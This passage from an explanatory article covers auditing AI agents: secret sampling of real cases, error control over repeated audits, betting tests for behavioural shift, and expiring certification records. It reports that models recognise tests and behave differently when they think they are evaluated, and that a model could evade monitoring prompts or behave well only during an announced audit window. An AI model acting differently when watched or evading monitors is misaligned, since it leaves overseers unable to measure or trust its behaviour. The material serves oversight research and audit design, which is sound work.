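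cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this distinction about the same model. Anthropic's own audit examined the model's internal activity and found that in 43% of transcripts, treating the situation as a test influenced a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

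Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what deVadoss assumes. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

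The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because ignoring a suspicious message is the right response to such an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but an auditor still cannot assume that the real failure rate is at least as high as the rate on a recognisable test.

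Agents that hide their failures during a test lower its sensitivity. If failing agents recognise the test and pass it 60% of the time, the sensitivity is at most 0.4, and the upper bound on the share of failing agents after 100 clean tests rises from 2.95% to at least 7.4%. Agents on the same model may also recognise the same tests, so retesting them adds little information.

### Sampling real use in secret

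deVadoss proposes auditing a random selection of the system's real cases, chosen so that the system cannot tell which ones count:

1. The auditor randomly selects, say, 400 of the next 10,000 real cases by their position in the queue.
2. Before the first case arrives, the auditor publishes a commitment, a code computed from the list and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and the auditor cannot change the list later without a mismatch.
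3. The system handles all 10,000 cases as usual.
4. The auditor judges the outcomes of the 400 selected cases, then publishes the list and the random number so that others can check them against the code.

The system has no information about whether the case it is handling is on the list, so its failure rate on the selected cases is, on average, the same as on all 10,000. If it behaves better on every case because any of them might be audited, users benefit too. In deVadoss's simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% has a 0.2% chance of a false certificate under this procedure, however good it is at recognising tests. The selected cases also follow the real mix of work, so the auditor need not trust the operator's declaration for that period.

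The procedure requires records good enough to judge a case afterwards, and the system must not be able to detect the judging while it works. The judge must be independent of the operator, who could otherwise corrupt the audit by controlling the verdicts, without interfering with the selection. Replaying old cases in a simulator is not equivalent. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations.

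Other limits would remain even with better records. The failures would still happen to real users. A trigger that occurs in one case out of 10,000 has only a 4% chance of appearing in a sample of 400, so an auditor still needs constructed tests for rare dangers. A system with information that the audit covers only the next 10,000 cases could behave well on those and worse afterwards. Continuous sampling with no announced end would make this harder.

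The regulator can also use the same sample to check the auditors. If an auditor certified a failure rate of 2.4% based on recognisable tests, and the failure rate in the sealed sample is about 6%, the regulator can score the auditor's forecast with the same kind of squared penalty. Running both kinds of audit on one system also gives an estimate of the effect of recognising a test, the figure cheema asks for. deVadoss suggests trying this on a real programming agent, with executable checks to judge its work.

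### Updates and repeated audits

Even an unbiased result describes only the system and the period it came from. Each of deVadoss's claims covers one frozen configuration, so any update requires a new audit.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) look for a less strict rule. Their auditor learns in advance which models the operator might switch to, and uses the audit data to identify those that would keep the audited property unchanged. The main property they study is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. An earlier method required an updated model to give the same answers on the audit cases, which in practice ruled out meaningful updates. Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor can identify all the acceptable updates if there are finitely many candidates, but not if they come from a class of unlimited complexity. An operator with three planned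 configurations for agent 417 could similarly have the auditor test all three at once.

Otherwise the operator goes through a new audit after each update, and false certificates build up. If a system is exactly at the limit and each audit independently has a probability α of passing it, the probability of at least one false certificate in u audits is

1 − (1 − α)^u.

With α = 5% and 24 audits, this is 71%. The 23% given earlier for deVadoss's third study is lower partly because only about three in ten of the simulated audits involved a deployment at the limit. Also, the number of allowed failures has to be a whole number, so with 400 cases a rule with a nominal error level of 5% has an actual level of about 3.6%.

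The next table compares this constant 5% level, which deVadoss calls a fixed reset, with the two alternatives mentioned earlier. Halving starts at 2.5%, so the levels never add up to more than 5%. α-investing is the scheme that restores some of the error allowance. The operator stakes part of the allowance on each audit, loses the stake if the audit ends without a certificate, and earns a fixed amount if it ends with one.

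| Schedule | At least one false certificate | Marginal false discovery rate | Acceptable deployments that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reset | 23% | 1.6% | 94% |
| Halving | 1% | 0.3% | 21% |
| α-investing | 34% | 2.7% | 92% |

The marginal false discovery rate is the expected number of false certificates divided by the expected total number of certificates plus 0.95. When there are many certificates, it is close to the share that are false.

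Halving the error level eventually makes the audit too strict for a fixed sample size. By the fifteenth audit, the error level is about 0.00015%, which allows only two failures in 400 cases. An acceptable deployment in the simulation fails 2% of the time, or eight times in 400 on average, so it passes that audit about 1% of the time. An operator can avoid this by running more tests. With 1,600 cases, the fifteenth audit would allow 42 failures, and the same deployment would pass more than 95% of the time.

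On these numbers, the fixed reset does better than α-investing in every column, partly because under α-investing an operator with many certificates builds up a large allowance and can then stake more than 5% on an audit. But α-investing does guarantee that the marginal false discovery rate stays at or below 5% whatever the mix of deployments. If all 24 audits involved a deployment at the limit, the expected number of false certificates would be at most 0.05 under α-investing, compared with about 0.85 under the fixed reset. α-investing is therefore much more useful to a regulator who expects many poor applicants than to one who expects mostly good ones.

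All three schedules almost never certify a deployment that fails 8% of the time, so in these simulations the build-up mainly affects systems near the limit. An operator could also escape halving or α-investing by registering each update as a new deployment with a fresh allowance. deVadoss would therefore give each company a single allowance to divide as it chooses. If a company divided a 5% allowance equally among 1,000 agents, showing that one agent fails at most 5% of the time would take 194 clean runs instead of 59.

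### Detecting a change after the audit

Between audits, the operator needs a way to notice that a system has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare the current model with the audited one by means of a betting game:

1. Give the same prompt to both models and score each answer between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is.
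2. Place a bet that the two scores will differ in a particular way. A small neural network chooses the bet, using only the results of earlier prompts.
3. Multiply the bettor's wealth, which starts at 1, by the result of the bet.
4. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Otherwise train the network on the new result and continue with the next prompt.

If the model has not changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. This limit holds however long the monitoring continues, even if the operator checks after every prompt. If the model has changed in a way the network can learn, the wealth tends to grow. If it grows by 10% per round, for instance, it passes 20 after 32 rounds.

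Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small language models in stages. The test detected a change in the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

Operators may not want an alarm for every trivial change, so the test has a tolerance, which reduces the winnings in each round. In one experiment, the researchers set the tolerance to the difference that changing only the sampling settings produces. The test still detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks. One version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. Operators should therefore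 run the check even when an update looks harmless.

An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but the change may be an improvement. The test also detected a switch to a much better translation model, usually within 100 prompts. The test needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, and Richter and colleagues warn that it can miss hidden faults that ordinary prompts do not trigger. A model that recognises the monitoring prompts could also evade the test.

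A company that monitors 1,000 unchanged agents at a 5% false-alarm rate could average up to 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the fleet at 5%, it can raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 20,000. If the test statistic grows 10% per round, detection would then take 104 rounds instead of 32.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a different monitor checked for a rise in the failure rate over 1,000 cases. When the rate jumped from 2% to 20%, it always raised the alarm, after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose from 2% to 8%, it raised the alarm in only 45% of runs, although 8% is well above the permitted limit.

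### What a claim about one system must record

Because monitoring can miss a change, deVadoss gives every claim an expiry. The operator has to withdraw the claim and switch to a fallback, such as a human, when the claim expires, the monitor raises an alarm or the configuration no longer matches. Suppose the operator of agent 417 repairs its handling of refunds, and a sealed audit then finds no failures in 99 real cases. A usable record would contain:

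| Item | Example for agent 417 |
|---|---|
| Configuration | A code computed from the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, which changes if any of them changes |
| Cases covered | Real cases from November 2026, half of them routine questions and half refunds |
| Result | No failures in 99 randomly selected cases |
| Claim | Failure rate of at most 3%, with 95% confidence |
| Date of audit | 1 December 2026 |
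| Expiry | After 1,000 further cases, or earlier if the configuration changes or the monitor raises an alarm |
| Monitoring | False-alarm rate of 5% |
| Fallback | Human staff take over |

Having an audit expire after a set number of cases limits the harm an unnoticed change can do. If the failure rate rose from 2% to 8% immediately after the audit, the next 1,000 cases would include about 60 additional failures. An operator who could not tolerate that many would need a lower case limit. For an agent that handles few cases, an expiry date may be a useful second limit, because the outside world can change before the agent reaches the case limit.

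Other industries already have approvals that lapse. deVadoss notes that an aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate is effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market and again after a substantial modification, but deVadoss notes that the Act does not specify the confidence at which the result holds. He also argues that a recorded expiry would clarify legal responsibility, since an operator who kept using an agent past its expiry would be breaching a duty it had itself filed.

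Memory is the hardest item to record. If agent 417 stores something new after every case, its configuration changes every time and the claim expires almost at once. The operator can reset the memory to the audited state before each case. If the agent needs to keep its memory between cases, the auditor can instead fix the rules for what it may store and sample cases from early and late in its deployment.
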